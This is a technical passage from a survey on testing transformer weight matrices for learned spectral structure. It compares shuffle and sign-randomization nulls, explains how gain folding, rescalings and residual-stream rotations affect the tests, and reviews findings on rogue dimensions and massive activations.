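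The quasar data from the previous section may show the same effect. Signflip parallel analysis selected two components with upper-edge comparison and four with pairwise comparison, while biwhitening selected seven. Hong and colleagues suggest that rescaling probably revealed components that noise had hidden. A spike in a balanced core is therefore evidence of alignment relative to the row and column scales, but it may correspond to a direction that W itself barely stretches.

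## Normalization layers and rescalings that leave the function unchanged

Row and column scales are partly arbitrary, because two sets of transformer weights can compute exactly the same function but have different row norms, column norms and singular values. A test result may therefore depend on which set the researcher loaded.

### Folding the gains

A normalization layer rescales the residual vector to x̂, then multiplies each coordinate x̂_j by a gain g_j. Output i of the read matrix W is therefore Σ_j W_ij g_j x̂_j, which depends on W and g only through the products W_ij g_j.

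Gain folding multiplies each column j of the weight matrix W by the normalization gain g_j. The result is W diag(g), where diag(g) is the diagonal matrix of gains. If the gains are then set to 1, the model computes the same outputs, but column j is |g_j| times as long and the singular values are usually different.

TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, part of a library for inspecting language models, by default folds the normalization gains into the matrices that read through the layer, while the original checkpoint keeps the gains separate. One argument for folding is that the same function can be stored with different matrices. Doubling a gain and halving the matching column in every matrix that reads through that layer changes neither the model's outputs nor the folded matrices.

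### Which randomizations commute with folding

Column-wise shuffling and sign randomization both commute with folding. A column-wise shuffle fills position (i, j) with an entry W_kj from the same column. Folding multiplies the whole column by g_j, so the result is W_kj g_j whichever step comes first. Sign randomization puts ±W_ij at position (i, j), and the result is ±W_ij g_j in either order.

A row-wise shuffle can move W_ik into position (i, j). Folding the gains into the weights before the shuffle multiplies this entry by g_k, while folding them in afterward multiplies it by g_j. The results differ unless the two gains are equal or the entry is zero. A global shuffle has the same problem.

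For example, take the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and gains of 10 for the first column and 1 for the second. Swapping the entries of the second column gives rows (10, 4) and (30, 2) whether we fold in the gains before or after the swap. Swapping the entries of the first row makes that row (2, 10) if we fold in the gains before the swap and (20, 1) if we fold them in after.

If the gains are fixed and nonzero, the column-wise and sign hypotheses hold for the folded matrix exactly when they hold for the stored one. The global and row-wise hypotheses can hold for one matrix and fail for the other.

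Folding can change the p-value even when the hypothesis stays the same, because the test compares singular values, and folding can change those of the original and its copies by different amounts. In the next table, W is a 1000 by 1000 matrix of unit-variance noise plus a signal of strength 100 with balanced signs. Half of the columns have gain 1 and half have gain 3, and the signal lies only in the columns with gain 1. The values are largest singular values, in the large-matrix approximation.

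| Matrix | Original | Global shuffle | Row-wise shuffle | Column-wise shuffle | Sign randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, gains separate | 63 | 63 | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Noise, gains folded | 164 | 141 | 141 | 164 | 164 |
| Noise and signal, gains separate | 110 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Noise and signal, gains folded | 164 | 142 | 142 | 164 | 164 |

With pure noise, folding produces a false positive under the global and row-wise nulls but not under the column-wise and sign nulls. When the signal is present, it is detectable in the stored matrix under all four nulls. After folding, it is no longer detectable under the column-wise and sign nulls, because the columns with gain 3 now contribute much larger noise. There is still an excess over the global and row-wise nulls, but it would be almost the same without the signal.

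A signal in the columns with gain 1 needs a strength of about 120 in W to produce a spike in the folded matrix, compared with 31.6 before folding. A signal in the columns with gain 3 needs only about 27. Folding therefore makes signals easier to detect in the coordinates that the gains amplify. This makes sense if the test is meant to measure how strongly the layer responds to its normalized input, but the report of a test should state which version of the matrix it used.

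### Means that have no effect

The two common normalization layers, LayerNorm and RMSNorm, both rescale the residual vector, but LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean first. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) writes LayerNorm as four steps: subtract the mean, divide by the vector's length, multiply by the gains and add an offset. The gains can be folded into the next matrix and the offset into its bias. The entries of x̂, the vector that enters the folded matrix, then sum to zero.

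LayerNorm subtracts the mean from its input, so the entries of the normalized vector x̂ sum to zero. Adding a constant c to every entry of row i of a folded read matrix after LayerNorm changes output i by c times this sum, which is zero. The row means of the matrix therefore have no effect on its output.

Row means can still dominate the spectrum, as the planted ones did in the earlier example. Subtracting each row's mean before randomizing keeps the resulting spike from hiding real signals in the row-wise test or being counted as structure in the other three tests.

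The gains have to be folded into the weight matrix before row means are subtracted. In the folded matrix, adding the same constant c to every entry in a row leaves the function unchanged. The equivalent change to the stored matrix adds c/g_j in column j, so with gains of 1 and 3 it adds c in some columns and c/3 in the others. Subtracting ordinary row means from the stored matrix would therefore generally change the function.

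Under RMSNorm, the entries of x̂ need not sum to zero, and a row mean adds its value times their sum to that row's output. The row means are therefore part of the computation and should stay in the matrix unless the research question excludes them. According to the TransformerLens documentation, users should likewise turn off weight centring for RMSNorm models.

LayerNorm removes the mean of the residual vector, so if every layer that reads the vector applies LayerNorm first, adding the same number to every entry in a column of a write matrix has no effect. The unembedding turns the final residual vector into one score per vocabulary token, and adding the same number to every score also leaves the output probabilities unchanged.

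| Matrix | Means without effect | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Read matrix, gains folded | row means | LayerNorm |
| Write matrix | column means | LayerNorm before every reader |
| Unembedding, gains folded | row means | LayerNorm |
| Unembedding | column means | only the output probabilities matter |

### Trading scale between paired matrices

Attention compares queries with keys by multiplying them, so doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix leaves every prediction unchanged. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, lists the pairs that can trade scale exactly:

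- the query and key matrices
- the value and output matrices of attention
- the up and down projections of a feed-forward block that uses ReLU or SwiGLU

Multiplying ReLU's input by a positive constant scales its output by the same constant. A ReLU block therefore computes the same function if its up projection is multiplied by a positive constant and its down projection is divided by that constant. This rescaling also preserves a SwiGLU block's function exactly, as long as the gate matrix stays fixed, because SwiGLU multiplies the up projection's output by a separate gating signal. The rescaling does not preserve a GELU block's function, because GELU's output is not proportional to its input.

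Rescaling a whole matrix does not affect any of the tests, so the rescalings that matter are those of single channels. Ding explains that multiplying row i of the value matrix by c and dividing column i of the output matrix by c cancel exactly, and that the same holds for a row of the up projection and the matching column of the down projection. In Ding's measurements, these edits changed the loss only at the level of rounding error.

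Rotary position embeddings restrict how queries and keys can be rescaled without changing the function. These embeddings encode a token's position by rotating pairs of coordinates, so the two weight rows that produce a pair must be scaled by the same factor. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that query heads sharing a key head must also share factors.

Row-wise shuffling commutes with rescaling the rows, because each entry stays in its row and so keeps the same scale factor. Column-wise shuffling does not, which is the reverse of the earlier result for rescaling columns.

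| Rescaling | Global shuffle | Row-wise shuffle | Column-wise shuffle | Sign randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columns, as in gain folding | does not commute | does not commute | commutes | commutes |
| Rows, as in the value matrix | does not commute | commutes | does not commute | commutes |
| Rows and columns | does not commute | does not commute | does not commute | commutes |

Suppose the value matrix is 1000 by 1000 unit-variance noise. Multiplying one row by 5 and dividing the matching column of the output matrix by 5 gives the earlier large-row example. This rescaling creates a spike without changing any output, and the spike counts as structure under the global and column-wise nulls.

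A researcher can remove this dependence by using the largest singular value of the balanced core as the test statistic. Rescaling rows or columns by positive factors leaves the core unchanged, and negative gains only flip the signs of whole columns, which does not affect its singular values. Balancing depends only on magnitudes, so randomizing the signs before or after it gives the same result. With sign randomization as the null, the p-value is therefore the same for all these versions of the matrix, and the exact false-positive guarantee still holds. However, a spike in the core may still correspond to a direction that W itself barely stretches.

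An attention head's value and output matrices can change in many more ways than row and column scaling without altering the head's function. Any invertible matrix can multiply the value weights if its inverse multiplies the output weights, so the function fixes only the product of the two matrices. An experimental TransformerLens option, off by default, refactors each head so that all nonzero singular values of its output matrix are 1 and its value matrix holds the singular values of the product. A spike in the singular values of either matrix alone therefore depends on how the product is factored, which the head's function does not determine.

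### Rotating the residual stream

A more serious objection applies to all four schemes, because the residual stream can be rotated without changing the network's function. With the gains folded, RMSNorm only divides the residual vector by its length, which a rotation does not change. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix of the same dimension as the residual stream. If we replace every read matrix W with WQᵀ and every write matrix W with QW, including the embedding and unembedding, the write matrices produce a rotated residual stream and the read matrices undo the rotation.

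Ashkboos and colleagues proved that the new network computes the same function. *ARO* (2026), a study of optimizers, stresses that the rotation has to act on all these matrices together. LayerNorm models need conversion first because, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, subtracting the mean removes the component along one particular direction, the one in which all coordinates are equal. These models become equivalent RMSNorm models once the gains are folded in and the column means are removed from everything that writes to the stream.

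Rotating a read matrix preserves all row norms and the angles between rows, as well as the singular values, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out for input-side rotations in general. But it mixes the columns. The table shows how this affects the nulls for two of the earlier 1000 by 1000 examples.

| Read matrix | Original | Global shuffle | Row-wise shuffle | Column-wise shuffle | Sign randomization |
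|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large column | 161 | 64 | 64 | 161 | 161 |
| Large column, after a random rotation | 161 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Balanced signal | 164 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Balanced signal, rotated into one column | 164 | 64 | 64 | 164 | 164 |

A random rotation spreads the large column over all 1000 columns, where it looks like a balanced signal, and the inverse rotation gathers a balanced signal into one column. The column-wise and sign nulls lead to opposite conclusions about two models with identical outputs and singular values.

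For any given read matrix, some rotation Q prevents these two tests from finding anything. If Q turns the top right singular vector v₁ into the first coordinate axis, the first column of the rotated matrix has length σ₁. Both schemes preserve that length, so no copy scores below the rotated matrix and the p-value is 1, however strong the alignment was before the rotation. Because all the matrices share Q, a rotation that does this for one will not usually do it for the others.

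Such rotations are standard in model compression. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, fold the gains and then rotate the weights with a randomized Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same magnitude. This spreads unusually large activations over all coordinates, which makes the model easier to store in 4 bits. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) instead searches for the rotations that make the weights easiest to compress. Column scales measured after either kind of rotation may differ greatly from those that training produced.

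### Why the original coordinates still matter

The objection shows that a large column is not a property of the function, but it can still be a property of the trained weights, because the result of common training methods can depend on the coordinate system. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterwards. Stochastic gradient descent produces the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, produces a different one.

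Adam adjusts the step size of each weight using a running average of that weight's squared gradients, and squaring entry by entry does not commute with rotation. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that Adam's updates commute only with rotations that reorder coordinates or flip their signs. Singh tested this inside attention heads, where rotating the queries and keys together leaves the function unchanged. Two transformers that differed only by such a rotation remained indistinguishable under gradient descent. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56%.

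A 200-million-parameter model studied in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) supports both the objection and the reply. The model used RMSNorm with a single shared gain, and randomly rotating it after training barely changed its loss. Yet its activations were concentrated on particular coordinates. Their kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that equals 3 for Gaussian values, was far above 3 in the original coordinates. In models with ordinary LayerNorm, a random rotation brought the kurtosis down to almost exactly 3. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the Adam optimizer caused the concentration but did not claim to have proved it.

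Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, compared optimizers. GPT-2 models trained with Adam had a kurtosis of 140, those trained with the similar optimizer RMSProp had 70, and those trained with stochastic gradient descent had about 3. The models trained with stochastic gradient descent also fit the data worst, so their low kurtosis could be a result of weaker training. But a version of Adam that works in rotated coordinates, combined with a modified attention softmax, lowered kurtosis to 3.1 without reducing performance.

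It therefore makes sense to ask whether single coordinates explain a spike in an Adam-trained model. In 1000 dimensions, the largest component of a random unit vector is typically about 0.11, so a top singular vector with a component of 0.95 is far more aligned with one coordinate than chance would explain. One check is to repeat the sign test on WQᵀ for several random rotations Q. If sign randomization reproduces the spike only in the original coordinates, the spike depends on those coordinates. This result describes how training arranged the weights, and other weights could compute the same function without that arrangement.

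The split of scale between paired matrices can also affect later training, even when it has no effect on the model's current outputs. Kim rescaled the pairs in a partly trained 123.8-million-parameter model, which barely changed its loss at that point. After further training, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 3.78 higher than the unedited model's. Rebalancing the pairs during training removed almost all of the difference.

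The nulls also differ in how they respond to sign flips. Flipping the signs of some residual coordinates preserves the function of an RMSNorm model, and Adam treats the two versions alike. In a read matrix, this flips the signs of whole columns, which does not affect the column-wise and sign tests. But flipping half the columns of the matrix with the planted grand mean turns that mean into column means of opposite sign. The global and row-wise nulls then fall from 164 to 64, although the original singular value stays at 164. For the write matrices, the flips act on rows, so they leave the row-wise and sign tests unchanged.

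The case for using the original coordinates is weaker with other optimizers. Singh shows that gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo are all equivariant to rotations. Muon adjusts its steps along the singular directions of the gradient matrix, not entry by entry. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that a Muon variant was used to pretrain the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Some preference for the original coordinates may remain, because Muon training usually relies on Adam for embeddings and many models have a separate gain for each coordinate. For models trained with Muon, researchers should measure coordinate alignment before treating a large column as evidence of how training works.

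## Row scale, column scale and rogue dimensions in trained transformers

The choice of shuffle matters more when the rows and columns of trained matrices differ more in scale. Ding provides the most detailed measurements of these differences, from two sets of models. The first set is six-layer Llama-style models with 70 million parameters and a residual stream of 512 coordinates, which Ding trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The second is four public Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters.

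### Scale fields and their widths

To compare the rows of a matrix, Ding takes the natural logarithm of each row's scale and subtracts the median over all rows. The resulting numbers form the row scale field, and the same procedure on the columns gives the column scale field. The width of a field is its standard deviation. A width of 0.1 means that row scales typically differ from the median row scale by about 10%.

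Rows drawn from the same noise distribution also have a nonzero width, because each row is a finite sample. With n Gaussian entries per row, the width is about 1/√(2n), or 0.031 for n = 512. The table gives median widths from 12 of the 70-million-parameter runs, covering four data conditions and three random seeds. Ding measured each run at four points in its first 5,000 steps.

| Matrix | Row width | Column width | Side with the main differences |
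|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.16 | 0.06 | rows |
| Key | 0.17 | 0.08 | rows |
| Value | 0.13 | 0.11 | both |
| Attention output | 0.12 | 0.16 | columns |
| Gate | 0.19 | 0.07 | rows |
| Up | 0.18 | 0.08 | rows |
| Down | 0.09 | 0.20 | columns |

In all seven, the wider field is on the side that indexes attention-head channels or feed-forward hidden units, not the residual stream. The residual side is more even, although value columns and attention output rows still have widths of 0.11 and 0.12. The value columns follow a persistent pattern over residual coordinates that also appears in other read matrices. In the feed-forward matrices, the wider side can change during training.

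When two matrices share a channel, their scales along it become correlated during training. Each row of the up projection feeds one hidden unit, and the matching column of the down projection multiplies that unit's output. After 30,000 steps, the log scales of these rows and columns had a correlation of about 0.90. For value rows and attention output columns, the correlation was 0.95 to 0.96. Before training, all these correlations were close to zero.

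In the query and key matrices, row scale follows the rotation frequency that the rotary position embedding gives each pair of rows. Ding trained two models from the same starting weights on the same data, but assigned the same set of frequencies to different rows in one of them. Matching rows by frequency gave a correlation of 0.98 between the two models' scale profiles for both matrices, while matching them by position in the matrix gave 0.01 and 0.06. In two more pairs of runs, row scale also followed frequency more closely than position.

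### How the widths change during training

Differences in scale appear early but do not always last. In three 30,000-step runs from Gaussian starting weights, every type of matrix had a width of 0.10 to 0.13 on its main side by step 800. The query and key fields kept widening, to 0.174 and 0.231 by the end of training. A typical key row was therefore about 26% larger or 21% smaller than the median.

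Value rows and attention output columns were most unequal in scale around step 3,200, and the width of their spread then narrowed to about 62% of that peak. The widths of the feed-forward fields narrowed further. The gate field ended at 0.072, the up field ended 27% above its initial width, and the down field ended within 4% of its initial width. By the end, the columns of the down projection were about as equal in scale as columns of noise, although they had been clearly unequal earlier.

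Training conditions affect how the widths change during training. In a single run without position embeddings, the value field kept its width from step 3,200 to step 30,000, and the query field ended wider than in the comparable run with position embeddings. The feed-forward fields narrowed again.

The query and key widths are large enough to affect a test. Suppose a 1000 by 1000 noise matrix has an average variance of 1, and half its rows are larger than a middle value by a factor of 1.26 while the other half are smaller by the same factor. This gives the key width of 0.231. The bulk edge is then 67.4, compared with 63.2 after a global or column-wise shuffle. The query width of 0.174 gives an edge of 66.0. These gaps of 7% and 4% come from noise alone, and they would be larger with a more realistic spread, where a few rows are far from the middle.

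### What remains after balancing

Dividing out the row and column scales leaves the balanced core. In Ding's models, the core's magnitudes ended up within 0.26% of a Gaussian's through the 99th percentile, whatever the starting distribution. Balancing does not force this match, since at the start of training the Laplace and uniform cores differed from the Gaussian one by about 40%, in opposite directions. They took up to 10,000 steps to converge.

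The Pythia models show a similar pattern. Ding summarized the middle 80% of the magnitudes with a shape parameter, which is about 1.20 for Gaussian weights. After dividing out the scales of the main side, or of both sides for value matrices, Ding found a median shape between 1.193 and 1.205 for each type of matrix, though individual matrices varied more.

Agreement up to the 99th percentile does not cover the largest 1% of weights, which is about 2,600 entries in a 512 by 512 matrix. The 99th percentile of Gaussian magnitudes is 2.6 standard deviations, but a single entry has to reach about 22.6 standard deviations to produce a spike. A core could therefore match the Gaussian curve over the measured range and still contain entries that produce spikes.

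Gaussian magnitudes also don't imply that the entries are independent. The balanced signal of strength 158 in the earlier examples barely changes the distribution of magnitudes but produces a clear spike.

In larger models, the pooled weights do have a heavy extreme tail. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) examined entries larger than four times the standard deviation of their matrix. The key matrices of Llama 3 8B contain 234,239 such entries, or 0.17% of their entries, about 28 times the share expected under a Gaussian distribution. Setting them to zero lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 21.8 percentage points. They did not balance the matrices first, so the excess could come from unequal scale, from the core or from both.

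In models about 100 times as large as Ding's, these entries form bands along the rows of query matrices and the columns of attention output matrices, which supports Ding's choice of axes. Dewage and colleagues interpret the column bands as preferred output coordinates, but in the layout they describe, the columns of the attention output matrix correspond to attention-head channels and the rows to residual coordinates.

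### Whether the network uses these scales

Ding also edited the scales of a trained model to test whether its predictions depended on them. The edits act on three pairs of matrices that share channels: query and key, value and attention output, and up and down. Each shared channel has one scale in each matrix of the pair. Ding calls the sum of the two log scales the channel's gain. This gain is separate from the gains in normalization layers.

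The first edit moves scale from one matrix to the other without changing the paired gain, which leaves the function unchanged. The second, called flattening, gives every channel the same paired gain. Ding then restores each matrix's overall norm, and the balanced core also stays the same, so only the relative scales of the channels change. Ding applies each edit to all six layers at once, without further training. The table shows the increase in loss, in nats per token, on two samples of text. The last column compares the increase from flattening with the increase from random changes to the paired gains, adjusted for the size of each change.

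| Pair | Moving scale between matrices | Flattening, sample 1 | Flattening, sample 2 | Cost relative to random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key | about 0 | 0.143 | 0.164 | 3.2 to 3.3 times |
| Value and attention output | about 0 | 0.071 | 0.084 | 1.4 to 1.6 times |
| Up and down | about 0 | 0.010 | 0.016 | 2.0 to 3.1 times |

An increase of 0.143 nats raises perplexity by about 15%, while 0.010 raises it by about 1%.

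Training therefore produces differences in scale that the network uses, especially in attention. Flattening the strongest tenth of query-key channels caused about 80% of the loss increase seen when all of them were flattened. In the up and down matrices, flattening the weakest tenth raised loss more than flattening the strongest tenth.

The experiment does not show that each channel needs its particular scale. When Ding also shuffled the paired gains among channels, the model got worse by about as much as the flattening and random-change results together predict. All the edits used one checkpoint of one 70-million-parameter model and text from its training data. The evidence on how widths change also comes from small models, because Ding examined only the final checkpoints of the public Pythia models.

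### Rogue dimensions

A single extreme row or column can have little effect on the overall spread of scales. Suppose the log column scales of a 4096 by 4096 matrix have a standard deviation of 0.08, and one column becomes ten times as large. The standard deviation rises only to about 0.088, but the column produces a large spike in the singular value spectrum. Rogue dimensions, the residual coordinates with far larger activations than the rest, are the most likely place to find such columns.

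In *BERT Busters* (2021), Kovaleva and colleagues found that the normalization gains of rogue dimensions in BERT models were consistently among the largest or smallest. BERT normalizes after each addition to the residual stream, so these gains set the scale of the stream itself. Most current models instead normalize only the copy of the stream that a block reads.

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) showed that rogue dimensions dominate measures of similarity between tokens. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity was above 0.99 between tokens in the first position and 0.623 between tokens in other positions. The rogue dimensions responded strongly to the first position and to full stops.

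Later work focused on extreme values at a few tokens. Mingjie Sun and colleagues (2024) defined a massive activation as one larger than 100 in magnitude and at least 1,000 times the median in its layer, as cited by McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*. Yu and colleagues (2024) described super weights, individual weights with an outsized effect on a model.

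Some rogue dimensions don't involve massive activations. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes coordinates that are large at nearly every token and calls them residual sinks. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, coordinate 1423 is large at most tokens and massive at the first token. OpenAI's gpt-oss has residual sinks but no massive activations.

### What to expect in the weights

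A write matrix computes output j as the dot product of its row j and the activity inside the block. The output can be large because the row is large, the activity is large, or the two are closely aligned. A rogue dimension is therefore likely, but not certain, to have a large row in the write matrix.

On the read side, a rogue dimension may appear as an unusually large or small column, an unusual normalization gain, or both. A small gain can cancel a large column, so only the folded column, which is the column multiplied by its gain, shows how strongly the layer responds to the coordinate.

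### Measurements in write matrices

The clearest evidence comes from Llama 2 7B. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced its massive activations to the feed-forward block of the second layer. They persist through the residual stream until another feed-forward block near the end cancels them. In these two blocks, the down-projection rows for the affected coordinates contain a few abnormally large entries.

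Each of these entries multiplies the output of one hidden unit. The unit's rows in the gate and up projections point in nearly the same direction, and the block multiplies their outputs, so the response to an input along that direction grows roughly with the square of the input. Sun and colleagues note that Yu and colleagues observed the same pattern earlier. None of the four randomizations can test this alignment when applied to one matrix at a time, because the two rows belong to different matrices.

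In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025), An and colleagues found the same model's extreme weights in the down projections of the second layer and the last two layers. They describe these weights as lying in particular columns, but the columns appear to be rows in the convention used here, since each determines one output.

The trace may therefore resemble the planted single entry more than the planted large row. Llama 2 7B's down projection is a 4096 by 11,008 matrix, so a single entry produces a spike if it is more than about 82 times the typical weight. All four randomizations would preserve that spike, but not all of them would preserve a spike produced by a row with many moderately large entries.

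Some models produce extreme activations without unusually large weights. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) describes one in which the largest down-projection weight in the affected layers was 2.30, compared with 2.86 in the whole network. The paper attributes the activations to a few tokens that align with particular rows of the up projection, and to an activation function that then amplifies large positive values. In Qwen3-4B, by contrast, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to one layer whose normalization gains and feed-forward weights are unusually large and aligned.

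Weight decay affects how large these activations become. McClendon and colleagues trained a 51-million-parameter model and found that its peak massive activation was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay, so quadrupling the decay would roughly halve the peak. They also measured updates to the write-matrix rows that feed the largest coordinates in Pythia-410M. The raw gradients were far too weak to maintain these rows against decay, but Adam's rescaling made them strong enough. This fits the earlier evidence that Adam helps create differences between coordinates.

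Which coordinates become rogue dimensions depends on the random seed. Three versions of Pythia-410M trained with different seeds shared none of their three largest coordinates. In one run, these coordinates were already the top three by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Researchers therefore have to locate them separately in each model, even when the architecture and training data are the same.

### Measurements in read matrices

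Dewage and colleagues measured the norms of query, key and value columns and of attention output rows. They flagged any norm more than four standard deviations above the average for its matrix. The table gives the number of residual coordinates they flagged in at least three layers.

| Model | Query columns | Key columns | Value columns | Attention output rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
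| RoBERTa-base | 8 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| OPT-125M | 15 | 17 | 0 | 12 |
| Llama 1 7B | 21 | 51 | 2 | 15 |
| Llama 2 7B | 33 | 52 | 1 | 17 |
| Llama 3 8B | 87 | 98 | 44 | 43 |

Some coordinates have unusually large weight rows or columns throughout a model. In Llama 2 7B, coordinate 2533 has a large query column in all 32 layers, a large key column in 12 and a large attention output row in 13. Coordinate 1512 has a large attention output row in all 32 layers, but a large query or key column in only a few. If the layers were independent, such consistency would almost never occur by chance.

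These counts do not measure how large the flagged columns are. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix of noise, the standard deviation of the column norms is about 1.1% of their mean, so four standard deviations is only 4.4%. Column norms vary more in trained matrices, but a flagged column could still be well below 1.41 times the scale of the others, which is the size it needs to produce a spike.

The method also misses unusually small columns and does not account for normalization gains. Dewage and colleagues did not measure activations, so the link between the flagged coordinates and rogue dimensions is an inference.

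Their counts of large singular values are less informative than these norms. They report an average of 1,519 spectral outliers among the 4,096 singular values of each query matrix in Llama 2 7B. For a square matrix, they estimate the noise variance as half the median squared singular value. For pure noise, this estimate is about a third of the correct variance, so the resulting threshold would label about 1,290 singular values of a pure noise matrix of the same size as outliers. They note that their estimate is approximate and recommend shuffled-weight controls for future work on their entry-level analysis.

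Normalization gains can hide rogue dimensions on the read side. In a 24.6-billion-parameter model, Qiu and colleagues found that coordinate 304 had large activations at every token. Its gain fell as low as 0.004, while most gains stayed near 1. The model has 2,048 residual coordinates, so normalization limits each to √2048, or about 45, before the gain. A gain of 0.004 reduces that maximum to 0.18.

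Qiu and colleagues argue that the large coordinate serves to shrink the others. Because normalization fixes the vector's length, a very large coordinate leaves less for the rest. If its magnitude is a fraction r of the vector's length, the rest have a combined length of √(1 − r²) times the total, or 0.44 times for r = 0.9. The small gain then keeps the large coordinate from dominating the next layer.

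If the matching columns have ordinary size, gain folding makes them up to 250 times smaller. This is an inference, because Qiu and colleagues report the gains but not the column norms. Unlike a large column, one very small column among thousands has little effect on the largest singular value under any of the four randomizations.

McClendon and colleagues found that the gain at the largest coordinate was similar to those at other large coordinates, so the relation between gains and activation size is not specific to one coordinate. The large gains in Qwen3-4B show that gains can amplify the signals that produce massive activations, as well as suppress a rogue coordinate once it exists.

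### Large columns in the query-key product

Attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product. Without position embeddings, the score between a current token x and a context token z is xᵀ(W_qᵀW_k)z, up to a constant. Each row of W_qᵀW_k corresponds to a residual coordinate of the current token, and each column to a residual coordinate of the context token.

In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) argue that next-token training should make some of these columns unusually large. Each training example changes column k in proportion to coordinate k of the context token. When a model predicts each token only from earlier ones, tokens play different roles as context and as targets, and the theory predicts more high-norm columns than rows. Training on masked words uses context in both directions and should produce a more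 symmetric product.

To test this, Saponati and colleagues added up the norms of unusually large rows, did the same for columns, and measured the imbalance between the two totals. This imbalance was larger in models that predict the next token, including GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral models, than in encoder models such as BERT. In 12-layer models that the researchers trained, the difference developed during training and was strongest in later layers.

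Under the same update rule, a very large coordinate in a context token would produce a large change in the corresponding column. This suggests that rogue dimensions could cause the large columns, but the theory does not establish it. The query and key matrices receive the normalized vector after the gain is applied, and the gain may have suppressed that coordinate. Adam also rescales the updates.

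The counts by Dewage and colleagues only partly fit the theory. In all six models, the key matrices have a greater number of persistent large columns than the query matrices, but these models include BERT and RoBERTa, which are trained bidirectionally.

Column k of the product can also be large when column k of the key matrix is not. It equals W_qᵀ times column k of W_k, so it can be large because the key column points in a direction that W_qᵀ stretches strongly. Comparing the norms of the two columns would help separate unequal scale from alignment between the query and key matrices.

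## Matching the randomization to the claim

"Learned structure" can mean several things, and each needs a different null. In the table, "neurons" covers the hidden units of feed-forward blocks and the channels of attention heads.

| Claim about the spectrum | What the null must keep | Read matrix | Write matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reflects more than heavy-tailed entries | entry marginal | global shuffle | global shuffle |
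| It reflects more than neurons of unequal size | scale on the neuron side | row-wise shuffle | column-wise shuffle |
| It reflects more than a few residual dimensions | scale on the residual side | column-wise shuffle | row-wise shuffle |
| Directions are aligned beyond all channel scale | row and column scale | sign randomization or balanced-core shuffle | sign randomization or balanced-core shuffle |
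| Training put it there | the initial weights | comparison with the untrained matrix | comparison with the untrained matrix |

Neurons are the rows of read matrices and the columns of write matrices, so a row-wise shuffle of a read matrix corresponds to a column-wise shuffle of a write matrix. A study that applies a row-wise shuffle to every matrix in a transformer therefore tests a different claim on the query matrix, which reads, than on the down projection, which writes.

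An excess over a one-sided null supports only the claim listed for that null in the table. If a query matrix exceeds its row-wise shuffled copies, unequal neurons do not fully explain the excess, but a single large residual column could.

### Claims about training

A shuffle rearranges the trained entries, so it carries no information about the matrix before training. To show that training produced a spike, a researcher needs the initial weights W₀. The simplest test compares the largest singular values of W and W₀. The trained value also splits exactly into two parts,

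σ₁ = u₁ᵀW₀v₁ + u₁ᵀ(W − W₀)v₁,

where u₁ and v₁ are the top singular vectors of W. The first part comes from the initial weights and the second from the change during training.

When a spike is weak, the initial noise can contribute more to the largest singular value than the signal does. In the 1000 by 1000 example, adding a signal of strength 50 raises the largest singular value from 63 to 70. The signal contributes only 30 of the 70, and the noise contributes the other 40 because the top singular vectors partly align with it. With a signal of strength 158, the noise contributes only about 13 of 164.

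Weight decay complicates the subtraction because it shrinks the initial weights at every step. Ding's 30,000-step runs used a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that fell from 0.001 to 0.0001. Decay alone would shrink the initial weights to about 19% of their original size under these settings, so subtracting 0.19W₀ would make more sense than subtracting W₀.

Weight signs can retain traces of the starting point for longer. *Sign Lock-In* tracked the signs of a transformer's weights and found that typically well under half differed from their initial signs. About half would differ if the two were unrelated. Random-looking signs in a trained matrix may therefore be left over from initialization.

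Many public models are released without their initial weights. A new matrix drawn from the same initial distribution is a suitable baseline for the spectrum, but not for the split. Pythia's developers published the initial weights, and Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) used them in *Small Singular Values Matter* to follow one block of Pythia-410M through training. At the start, the singular vectors had no notable overlap with the main directions of the layer's input activity. After 1,000 updates, the singular vectors with large singular values overlapped with those directions in every type of matrix. This is good evidence that training produced the overlap, and shuffling the final weights could not have provided that evidence.

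### A procedure for one matrix

1. Store the matrix with outputs as rows, and note which side holds the residual coordinates.
2. Decide whether to fold in the normalization gains, and report the choice.
3. Subtract any means that cannot affect the output, after folding in the gains.
4. Record the grand mean, the largest entry, and the row and column scales.
5. Choose the null that matches the claim, then run all four schemes with the same number of copies.
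6. Compare the largest singular value with those of the copies, then compare the whole ordered spectrum rank by rank.
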